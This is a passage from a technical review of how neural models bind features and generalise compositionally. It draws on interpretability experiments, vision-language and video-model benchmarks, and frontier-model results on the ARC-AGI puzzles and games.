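| None | 76.5% | 76.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Separate colour and shape | 94.6% | 86.1% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Attention in stages | 93.9% | 92.3% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | – | – | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Either objective alone was enough for the simple task, but the harder task required both. Perception was easier than usual in these images because every object fitted exactly into one patch or a block of four.

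Vision-language models also seem to use markers. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* reports that they bind features through indices that depend on where an object is, not what it looks like, and traces some binding errors to failures of these indices.

### Attention as approximate binding

Dhayalkar describes attention as soft binding, with keys as roles and values as their fillers. A conventional program retrieves exactly the value stored under a variable's name, whereas attention returns a mixture of values. Dhayalkar predicts failures when similar roles interfere with each other, when attention spreads over many tokens, when one vector accumulates too many bindings, or when a role isn't separate from its filler. Dhayalkar proposes ways to test this but ran no experiments.

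Other studies support the prediction about similar roles. When Feng and Steinhardt gave two pairs nearly identical markers, accuracy fell to about 50%, and it recovered when they moved the markers apart. Overlap also occurred when the vectors of unused tokens collapsed, which made two unseen symbols hard to distinguish.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine open models with more bindings, using lists of up to 20 groups. Suppose one text says that Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second text, Joe loves ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the second text into the first. The model's new answer depends on what these activations contain.

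| Content of the copied activations | Answer to the first text |
|---|---|
| The position of the group in the question (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | pie |

Earlier studies with two or three groups had found that models go by position. With 20 groups, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position determined the answer only near the start and end of the list. In the middle it accounted for about 20% of answers, and many others fell on neighbouring groups. The name and the pointer gave sharper signals. The researchers could predict the models' behaviour by giving each group i the score

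$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N(i\mid i_P,\sigma^2)+w_{\text{lex}}\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the position, the name and the pointer pick out, and the w's are learned weights. The position term is a bell curve whose width σ grows towards the middle of the list, while the other two terms each favour a single group. In Google's Gemma 2, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. The position term alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from treating all groups as equally likely.

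Soft binding predicts this kind of blurring, but the neighbouring answers appeared after patching, when the three signals pointed to different groups. In normal use the signals agree, and the two sharper ones can correct the blurred one. The experiment therefore shows where binding is weak, but not that models make errors there. With 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the name signal weakened and the position signal almost vanished for most of the first half of the list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may explain why language models overlook information in the middle of long texts.

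Soft binding explains shortcuts less well. BERT's attention settled on a single token, which should make retrieval precise, but the model still failed on longer chains. Li and Webb's models failed on reversed roles, which fits the prediction about roles and fillers that aren't separate, but fully connected networks failed in the same way, so attention can't be the whole cause. Blurred retrieval also doesn't explain the reversal curse if Wang and Sun are right that the model represents the same person inconsistently as subject and as object.

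### Mechanisms that serve only some tasks

Even the markers that Feng and Steinhardt found in many tasks weren't universal. They gave Tulu, a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, film reviews to classify, with a list of options before each review. In one prompt, the label A stood for "positive" and C for "negative", and in another the labels were swapped.

The model stored the label directly with the option. This was tested with pairs of prompts in which "negative" had the same place in the list but a different label. Copying the activations at the last part of the word and the space after it from one prompt to the other almost completely switched the model to the first prompt's labels. If the model had used markers, the activations at the end of the word would have contained only the word and the number of its pair, so copying them should have changed nothing.

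A patching experiment can show how a model solves the problems in the experiment, but the model may use a different mechanism if the format changes slightly. The largest model in these studies had 72 billion parameters. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on the strongest commercial systems because the companies don't release the weights.

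## Released vision and video models tested on objects and physics

Outsiders can't inspect the inside of the strongest commercial models, but anyone can send them pictures or videos and check the results. These tests cover systems that people use, which have learned from far more varied images than any model trained on coloured shapes. Testers have less control, however, because they can't be sure which combinations are new to the model or retrain it with one thing changed.

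Testers can draw the same scene with five objects or fifty, or ask a model for the same fall under two strengths of gravity. These comparisons can locate a failure and sometimes separate a perception error from a reasoning error, but they can't show whether different training would have prevented the failure.

### Errors like those of hurried human vision

People who glimpse a crowded picture sometimes report an object that wasn't there, such as a red square when the picture contained a green square and a red circle. With more time, they look at the objects one by one and avoid the mistake. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 make similar errors. These are vision-language models, which take in a picture and answer in text.

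One task was to say whether a picture contained a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so neither colour nor shape alone gave the answer. In an easier version, the target was the only green circle among red ones, and all four models were perfect even with 50 other objects. On the harder version, they got about 90% right with five objects and did much worse as the number grew (guessing would score 50%). *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) found the same contrast in GPT-4o. Its accuracy stayed near 85% regardless of the number of other items when the target had a unique colour, but fell as items were added when the target shared its features with them.

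In the counting task, the models were very accurate with up to five objects and much less accurate with six or more. People have a similar limit when they have no time to count. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues take this as a sign that similar objects interfere with each other inside the model. But the prompt told the models to describe each object before giving the total, and it is easier to list twelve different objects without repeats than twelve identical ones.

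Campbell and colleagues also tested whether models make more errors when a picture's objects are easier to mix up. For example, if a picture contains a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle, a model that remembers the colours and shapes but not which go together could report a yellow X. The researchers asked models to describe every object in pictures of 8 to 15 objects. The models made more errors on pictures that contained more groups of three like this one.

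Binding doesn't explain every error in the study. The models also did relational match-to-sample, with all three pairs of objects in one image or each pair in its own image. With separate images, GPT-4v's matching accuracy rose from 91% to 99% and its accuracy at naming all the objects' features rose from 85% to 100%, so its difficulty was mostly in identifying objects in crowded images. Gemini Ultra 1.5 named all the features perfectly in both formats but matched the pairs correctly only 56% of the time with one image and 60% with three, so it failed to compare the relations between objects it had identified correctly.

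### The same tests on newer models

Much of this failure has disappeared in stronger models. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) repeated the search task with a red T among red Ls and black Ts. Each score in the table comes from 50 pictures of 32 letters, so 98% means one mistake.

| Model | Accuracy with 32 letters |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, without reasoning | 90% |
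| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

GPT-5.5 seemed to search letter by letter. When the T was present, the model used about five more reasoning tokens for each letter added to the picture, but added letters didn't increase token use when the T was the only red letter. Claude Opus 4.8 was equally accurate with a median of about five tokens in total, so the task doesn't require written steps.

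Opus did fail a test that looks simpler. When Wick showed it only vertical bars and asked whether one was tilted, it was right just 51 times out of 100. The bars were all alike, so there was nothing to bind. The cause might be poor perception of angle, or the word "tilted" in the question may have suggested the answer.

Similar scores don't show that models and people see in the same way. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, gave the same pictures of up to 256 items to 1,250 people and three small Google models that answered without reasoning. Conditions that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their error rates, but this may only mean that some pictures are harder for any observer. People were more accurate when the target was absent, while the models were often biased towards one answer. When the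 task was to find a plain yellow square among 255 textured ones, the models missed it about half the time but almost never reported one that wasn't there.

Counting has improved less evenly. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models in October 2026. For each one they found the largest number of black dots up to which it gave the exact count at least 80% of the time. They also used photographs of everyday objects. These are some of the results when the models answered with a single number:

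| Model | Dots counted reliably | Photos of 2–10 objects | Photos of 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 89% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 67% | 12% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 | 74% | 22% |

The dot limits are rough, and the estimate for Grok 4.20 could lie anywhere from 3 to 20. Models with a reasoning effort setting ran on low, and the OpenAI and Anthropic models tested were all smaller ones. Still, a limit of 150 dots is far above the 2024 limit of five objects. The two strongest Gemini models could count 60 separate dots but got about half of the photographs wrong, so their remaining difficulty is probably telling apart real objects that overlap or vary in appearance, rather than counting.

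Tests of commercial models can also become impossible to repeat. The provider withdrew one of the nine models, Qwen3-VL-32B, before Jia and colleagues had run their last controls.

### Pointing at objects one by one

If errors come from handling many objects at once, a model might avoid them by processing one object at a time. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this idea on Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language Transformer with about 8 billion parameters. The researchers confirmed that when the model searched for a target, it attended mostly to objects that shared a feature with the target. They then fine-tuned one copy to answer directly and another to write down each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering.

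After training on pictures of up to 10 objects, the copy that pointed also counted 11 to 15 objects well, while the direct copy's accuracy dropped to 0%. In the search task, both copies were almost perfect when the picture contained one target, as in training. Several targets should make the task easier, since finding any one of them is enough, but only the copy that pointed still did well, because the direct copy had learned a shortcut. These results are strong evidence that working in steps helps, because the researchers controlled the fine-tuning data. However, they had to write a pointing procedure for each task, and both copies struggled on photographs even with familiar numbers of objects.

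Tagging objects doesn't help a model count them if it puts the tags in the wrong place. Jia and colleagues gave the nine models they tested a tool that drew a numbered tag wherever the model chose. The tool rarely improved counting accuracy, and GPT-5 mini's accuracy at counting dots dropped from 48% to 18%. Its tags typically landed about 25 times as far from the object's centre as those of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

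The tags show where a count went wrong. For a photograph of 25 apples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed 24 tags, each on a different apple, and answered 24, so its only mistake was overlooking one apple. In crowded pictures most errors were omissions, but some models also lost track while counting. Qwen3-VL-8B changed its answer far more often when the researchers told it to go through the objects in reverse order than when it repeated the original order.

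### Finding the right object in a crowd

Even a simple question needs relational reasoning if the picture contains many similar objects. "What is the defect on the bottle?" is clear when there is one bottle, but with dozens the question has to specify which bottle, such as the one with a blue handle on the top shelf of the rightmost rack. Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, wrote 3,802 questions of this type, where the target shared the picture with an average of about 48 other objects of the same category.

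Among models from the GPT-5, Gemini, Qwen and InternVL families, the best score on real photographs was 52.8% for multiple-choice questions about an object's properties. The best score for counting was 56.7%, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses.

The researchers then marked the target in the picture, so the models no longer had to find it from the description. Accuracy on the questions about properties rose by about 15.5 points on average, which roughly measures how much the models lost by failing to follow the description. Even with that gain, the best model would still get about a third of the questions wrong. Greying out similar objects helped further, so clutter caused errors even when the target was marked. Prompting the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help, but zooming in on the relevant region did.

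Some failures occur on tasks that require little reasoning. *BabyVision*, by Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), contains 388 visual puzzles based on material for children under 12, such as following a tangled line from one end to the other. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7% and adults scored 94.1%. On the tangled lines, Gemini scored 13.2% and people scored 89.5%. Following a line doesn't require combining known relations, so a low score on this task is weak evidence about compositional generalisation.

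### Continuing a filmed event

Video models face a harder test because they have to show what happens next. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 real events, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each from three angles, making 396 eight-second videos. A model receives either the first three seconds or only the last frame of that clip, and generates the next five seconds. Most models also receive a written description that doesn't reveal the outcome.

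The Physics-IQ test uses footage of real events, since a model trained on ordinary videos might fail on computer-made scenes simply because they look unfamiliar. That objection applies to Kang and colleagues' videos of simple balls, and possibly to the synthetic scenes in IntPhys 2, a 2025 benchmark of intuitive physics.

The score compares where things move in the generated video with where they moved in the real one. A program marks every pixel whose brightness changes, which gives a map M of the motion, and calculates the overlap:

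$$\text{Spatial IoU}=\frac{|M_{\text{real}}\cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}}\cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

If a real ball rolls over 10 squares of a grid, and the generated ball rolls over 6 of those and 2 others, the first measure, overlap, is 6/12, or 0.5. A second measure compares the squares frame by frame, so a generated ball that takes the right path but always runs one square behind does well on the first measure and gets zero on the second. A third accounts for the amount of motion at each place, and a fourth is the average squared difference between pixels. The combined score is scaled so that the two real recordings of the same event score 100 against each other.

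| Model | What it saw | Architecture | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | Several frames | Transformer | 29.5 |
| Lumiere | Several frames | Mainly convolutional | 23.0 |
| Runway Gen 3 | One frame | Not published | 22.8 |
| VideoPoet | One frame | Transformer | 20.3 |
| Lumiere | One frame | Mainly convolutional | 19.0 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | One frame | Mainly convolutional | 14.8 |
| Pika 1.0 | One frame | Not published | 13.0 |
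| Sora | One frame | Transformer | 10.0 |

Transformers came both first and last, so the scores don't point to a weakness specific to Transformers. The scores fall short of 100 partly because a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. VideoPoet and Lumiere both did better with several frames.

Another part of the low score comes from the metric. Sora often cut to a different camera view despite instructions not to, and a cut changes pixels across the whole picture. Motamed and colleagues expect that its score would rise substantially if it kept the camera still. None of the four measures is a physical quantity such as speed or force, so a low score doesn't show which physical law a video broke.

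Generated videos can look real and still break the laws of physics. Given pairs of real and generated videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro identified the generated one 55.6% of the time for Sora, barely better than guessing, and 77.3% of the time for VideoPoet given several frames. In one Runway video, a lit match went into a glass of water, and a candle appeared from nowhere and caught fire, although each frame looked convincing. Realism and the physics score had no significant correlation across the eight model versions, but with so few versions the test could have detected only a strong one.

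### Scenes with the numbers written on them

The models in that table date from early 2025 or before. *Apple-π* (July 2026) tested newer ones to try to find the stage at which they fail. Its 400 scenes are simple mechanics problems, such as a ball rolling down a slope. A simulator produced 243 of them, the researchers recorded 121, and 36 came from the internet. The first frame has the relevant quantities written on it, such as a mass beside the ball or an angle beside the slope.

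Each scene has five tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. The model must copy the numbers, pick out the objects, choose the right equation from four options, draw the scene at a later moment, and generate the whole motion. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges the content and layout of the answers, and a program compares objects and paths with the correct ones. The researchers tested five video models and six models that both interpret and generate images. The image models drew a few key frames in the last task instead of a video, so their scores on it aren't strictly comparable with the video models' scores.

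| Model | Copy numbers | Pick out objects | Choose equation | Draw later state | Generate motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 (video) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Veo 3.1 (video) | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 (video) | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| GPT Image 2 (image) | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.41 |

Seedance 2.0 had the highest average of the video models, 0.473, and GPT Image 2 had the highest overall, 0.704. Every model in the table except VBVR-Wan2.2 did worst at generating the motion. VBVR-Wan2.2 scored close to zero on choosing equations, but it had to give its answer as legible text and a formula inside a video, so its score may reflect difficulty rendering text as much as failure to identify the physical law.

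The average scores of two models hardly changed when the researchers also supplied the quantities as text, so reading the numbers wasn't the main obstacle. In a common error, a model copied the arrow that showed a ball's initial velocity but then sent the ball in a different direction. This is a kind of binding error, since the model had the quantity but didn't apply it to the ball's motion.

Some scenes combine several physical laws, so that the speed at the end of one phase determines the next, as when a slope launches a ball into the air.

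| Model | Gravity | Collisions | Rest or steady motion | Several laws | Simulated scenes | Real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Eight of the 11 models scored lowest on the scenes with several physical laws. That fits a failure to combine familiar parts, but a scene with two phases also gives a model more to draw and more chances for a small error to grow. All 11 models did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. The laws are the same in both, so the models probably had more trouble recognising and tracking objects in real footage.

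### Changing one number

A video model can look right by always showing an ordinary fall, whatever conditions the prompt specifies. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether the generated motion changes when the prompt changes one physical quantity. They simulated 20 kinds of interaction between household objects, such as a sliding book hitting a can, under different values of gravity, friction and initial speed. Ten video models each generated 400 videos from 100 scenes and four styles of prompt.

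To measure gravity in a generated video, a program tracks the objects and replays the scene in a simulator with many values of gravity. The value whose replay best matches the tracks is the estimate ĝ, and the error is |ĝ/g − 1|, where g is the value in the prompt. Other quantities, such as friction, have to stay fixed in the replay because changing them can have the same effect on the motion as changing gravity. For example, a sliding book slows down at a rate of μg, where μ is the friction coefficient, so a rate of 4.9 m/s² could mean μ = 0.5 on Earth or μ ≈ 3 on the Moon.

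A second measure uses pairs of prompts on either side of a threshold where the outcome changes. In one pair, the prompts differ in how fast a book moves, and only the faster book knocks the can onto a shelf. A model passes only if both videos show the right outcome.

| Model | Gravity error | Friction error | Speed error | Single outcomes right near a tipping point | Both outcomes of a pair right |
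|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own videos | 3.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% | – | – |
| MiniMax-H3 | 73.5% | 68.7% | 76.8% | 67.0% | 23.1% |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 81.8% | 77.0% | 53.5% | 58.3% | 12.3% |
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 88.9% | 74.9% | 78.4% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| PhysRVG | 140.3% | 77.7% | 93.4% | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The low errors on the simulator's own videos show that the method measures physical quantities accurately when the motion is correct. The generated videos had much larger errors, even though the researchers counted only the 10% of results in each scene that constrained the quantity most tightly.

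The pairs matter because a model whose objects barely move can still get half of the single outcomes right, as PhysRVG did. It got none of the pairs right. The prompts for the last two columns described the expected outcome. Without that description, no model got more than 12.0% of the pairs right.

Some of the failure may come from how the models follow prompts rather than how they model physics. When a prompt set gravity to the Moon's 1.62 m/s², objects in MiniMax-H3's output fell as if it were 11.8 m/s², about seven times too strong but only about 20% above the Earth's. A model that has learned how things usually fall may not connect a number in the prompt to the motion in the video. Across all ten models, the gravity in the videos had almost no relation to the gravity in the prompts.

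Ordinary measures of video quality miss this. A video that repeated the first frame was closer to the true video, pixel by pixel, than any model's output. Physics-IQ's pixel comparison has the same weakness, though a frozen video would get zero on its three measures of motion. Judging only outcomes is also unreliable. Among 2,385 results for gravity, 929 had the right outcome but a large error in gravity, and 48 had a small error in gravity but the wrong outcome. The automatic judgements of outcomes are also noisy, agreeing with human ones on 79% of the events that both could judge.

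At least seven of the ten models that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested in PhysResponse are diffusion Transformers, including all the versions of Wan, HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX. The test included no comparable group of other architectures. Leading video models now generally use diffusion Transformers, according to *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026), and Kang and colleagues trained the same type of model on moving balls.

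Fine-tuning showed that some of the failure comes from the training data. The researchers trained the smaller Wan2.2 model on videos from 16 of the 20 kinds of interaction and gave it an extra component for reading numbers. On the four kinds left out of training, its gravity error dropped from 140.3% to between 39.8% and 68.6%, and its speed error from 93.1% to between 13.0% and 16.4%. The videos of these four kinds had the same objects and range of values as the training videos. More accurate physical quantities didn't always lead to more accurate outcomes. With the most detailed prompts, one of the two fine-tuned versions got only 4.8% of pairs right, compared with 8.3% for the original model.

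## Frontier language models on the ARC-AGI puzzles

Vision and video models often misread a scene before they start to reason about it. The ARC-AGI puzzles mostly avoid this problem, because a language model receives each puzzle as small grids of numbers. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a new rule from a few examples. For years language models scored so badly that critics cited the results as evidence that the models can't generalise. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8% on the second version of the test and 100% on the third, and the dispute is now about what produced the improvement.

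### A puzzle about two shapes

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the format in *ARC Prize 2025*. Each puzzle has two or more examples, typically three, and each example pairs an input grid with an output grid. The solver then gets a new input and has two attempts to produce the whole output. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. Here is a small puzzle in that format, with 0 for an empty cell:

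```
             Input        Output

Example 1    3 3 0 0      8 8 0 0
             3 3 0 0      8 8 0 0
             0 0 0 8      0 0 0 0

Example 2    2 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
             0 0 5 5      0 0 2 2
             0 0 0 5      0 0 0 2

Test         0 6 6 6      ?
             0 0 6 0
             4 0 0 0
```

The larger shape takes the colour of the smaller one, which disappears. So the 6s become 4s and the single 4 becomes 0. To find this rule, a solver has to group cells into objects, compare their sizes and pass a property from one object to the other. Learning that 3 turns into 8 doesn't help, because the second example has no 3s.

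The examples also fit a second rule, in which the most common colour turns into the rarest and the rarest turns into 0. This rule gives the same answer here, and a solver can apply it by counting cells without grouping them into objects. The rules would give different answers for a grid with one three-cell shape of colour 2 and two separate two-cell shapes of colour 5, because colour 2 has the largest shape and colour 5 has the most cells. Scoring depends only on the output grid, so a right answer doesn't show which rule the solver used.

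Chollet designed the puzzles to need no language or facts about the world. They rely on what he calls Core Knowledge, which children typically acquire before the age of four and which includes the concepts of objects, basic topology (for example, whether a shape encloses a space) and small whole numbers. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 critique, objects that the list is incomplete, since several puzzles use logical operations such as AND and OR that aren't on it.

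### From 0% to 95.8%

Every puzzle has its own rule, so a system can't prepare by memorising answers. Two people who tried the private puzzles of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97% and 98%. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), put GPT-3 at 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5% in 2024. Language models had grown much larger in those four years, so solving the puzzles seemed to require something that scale didn't provide.

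ARC-AGI-2 followed in early 2025, with the same format and harder puzzles. By May of that year, OpenAI's o3 had scored 53.0% on the first version but only 3.0% on the second, and *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) warns that scores below 5% are mostly noise. A survey from March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, compared seven systems on both versions and found that all of them did worse on the second. It attributes the drop to compositional depth, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially once a rule has more than two or three steps. The average person also did worse on the second version, but by much less, scoring 60% compared with 76% on the first.

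The table shows how quickly the scores then rose. Its 2026 figures come from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, early version | 75.7% | – |
| May 2025 | o3, medium reasoning effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 31% |
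| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

The first big jump in scores came with o3, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. The early version of o3 reached 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Ten of the models tested since June 2026 scored exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that test no longer distinguishes the strongest models.

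ARC Prize also runs a yearly Kaggle contest for offline systems. The 2026 rules forbid internet access during testing, which excludes GPT, Claude and other models that run on a company's servers. The contest's private puzzles are better protected than the ones used to test commercial models, because the latter puzzles have passed through the companies' servers and might have leaked. The winning team in 2025, NVARC, scored 24.03%. On 4 December 2026 ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won with 91.25% and that four teams had passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Leaked puzzles therefore can't be the general explanation for high scores on ARC-AGI-2.

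### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 short games. At each turn a model receives a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. It is not told the rules or the goal, so it has to try actions to find out which cells form an object, what each action does and what ends a level.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that when ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score by a leading model was 0.51%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78%. GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, so skill at those puzzles had hardly carried over to the ARC-AGI-3 games.

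OpenAI then looked for the cause in the harness, the software around the model. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it reported that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed one setting to keep the reasoning and another to summarise old material instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls compaction. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output.

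Chollet accepted such settings provided they are available to all users and testers report them along with the cost, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. ARC Prize now publishes two scores. One uses its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other uses the Provider Adapter, which preserves reasoning and summarises long histories using the company's own methods.

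| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games (OpenAI's test) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, an eightfold rise in two months that a change of harness can't explain. News reports in September often compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but the technology news site TNW pointed out that those two scores come from different harnesses.

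In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation also varied how much Astra reasoned before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning mostly helped Astra in the Standard harness, although Astra did better with none than with a little. In the adapter, the reasoning setting made almost no difference. At the "none" setting, Astra should have little private reasoning to carry from one move to the next, so most of the adapter's gain there probably comes from a better record of what Astra had already seen and done. Without a record of its earlier experiments, a model can't learn a game's rules from them, however well it reasons about each screen.

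### Action counts and Astra's notes

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on whether a player wins and how many actions they need. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public, who each had one attempt at any game they played. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The baseline was originally the second-best player's count, but one lucky early choice could then set a standard that nobody else could match. A level can score up to 115%, so good levels can make up for a slightly weak one.

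In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline is harder to beat than an average person's result because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. On the public games, people finished only 145 of 342 attempts, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people have beaten each one. But action counts don't include thinking time, and Astra had no limit on computing time between moves, while the testers had 90 minutes for about nine games.

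Astra developed a shorthand in the notes it carried forward. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for two moving parts, which Astra identified by their colour numbers. Another, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the player's position, that it carries nothing, and the direction it faces. Each entry binds a value to a named role in text. A written note stays exact however many moves follow, unlike the internal position signals that blurred in the experiments on long lists.

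The notes could reflect general reasoning or just a good habit from training on long tasks. Either way, they show that Astra succeeded partly by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, as the step-by-step models did in the controlled tests.

### Familiarity with the format

Chollet and colleagues argue that a system can overfit to ARC without seeing any hidden puzzles. If the public and hidden puzzles are similar enough, a model that has trained on a great deal of public material will not find the hidden ones very new. Their evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test prompt never mentioned ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to the value 3 as green and the value 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. Gemini had evidently learned about ARC in training, but Chollet and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google had trained on the puzzles deliberately,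 or how much the knowledge helped.

Developers have deliberately trained other systems for ARC. OpenAI trained the early o3 on the public training puzzles, and NVARC made heavy use of artificial puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes companies tuning their systems to ARC with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and search.

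Compositional generalisation requires new combinations, but the concepts being combined can be familiar. The engineer Vakde, who trained a small Transformer on the puzzles, writes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept in ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles also occurs in its training puzzles. A model that knows how to recolour, compare and delete shapes still has to find the combination that a new puzzle uses. Solving the puzzle wouldn't demonstrate compositional generalisation if the model's training had included the same combination in other colours. Pruthi and colleagues could count such near-copies in their string tasks, but outsiders can't count them in a commercial model's training data.

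ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence that familiarity doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the format was new in March and Astra had nearly mastered it by September. However, developers could practise on 25 public games, for which players had submitted nearly a million score records by the time of the foundation's study of human performance. Scores on the separate formats also suggest that improvement can be narrow. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's table doesn't list the harness used, so poor memory between moves may account for some of that gap.

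### Search and small networks

A program without a neural network can help test whether search is enough to solve the puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one that searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples, guided by hand-written detectors for Core Knowledge. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. That is close to the third-place score on the private puzzles in the 2025 contest, but far below the scores of 2026.

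Very small neural networks did better than their size would suggest:

| System | Parameters | Training before the test | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | Puzzles only | 45% | 8% |
| CompressARC | 76,000 | None | 20% | 4% |
| Vakde's Transformer | Small | None | 44% | 7% |

The Tiny Recursive Model keeps a draft answer and a separate working state, and improves both in up to 16 rounds. CompressARC starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, looking for the shortest description of its grids. Vakde trained an ordinary Transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using the training puzzles and the examples from the evaluation puzzles, with the test answers hidden. This Transformer matched the Tiny Recursive Model on ARC-AGI-1, so recursion doesn't seem essential to these scores.

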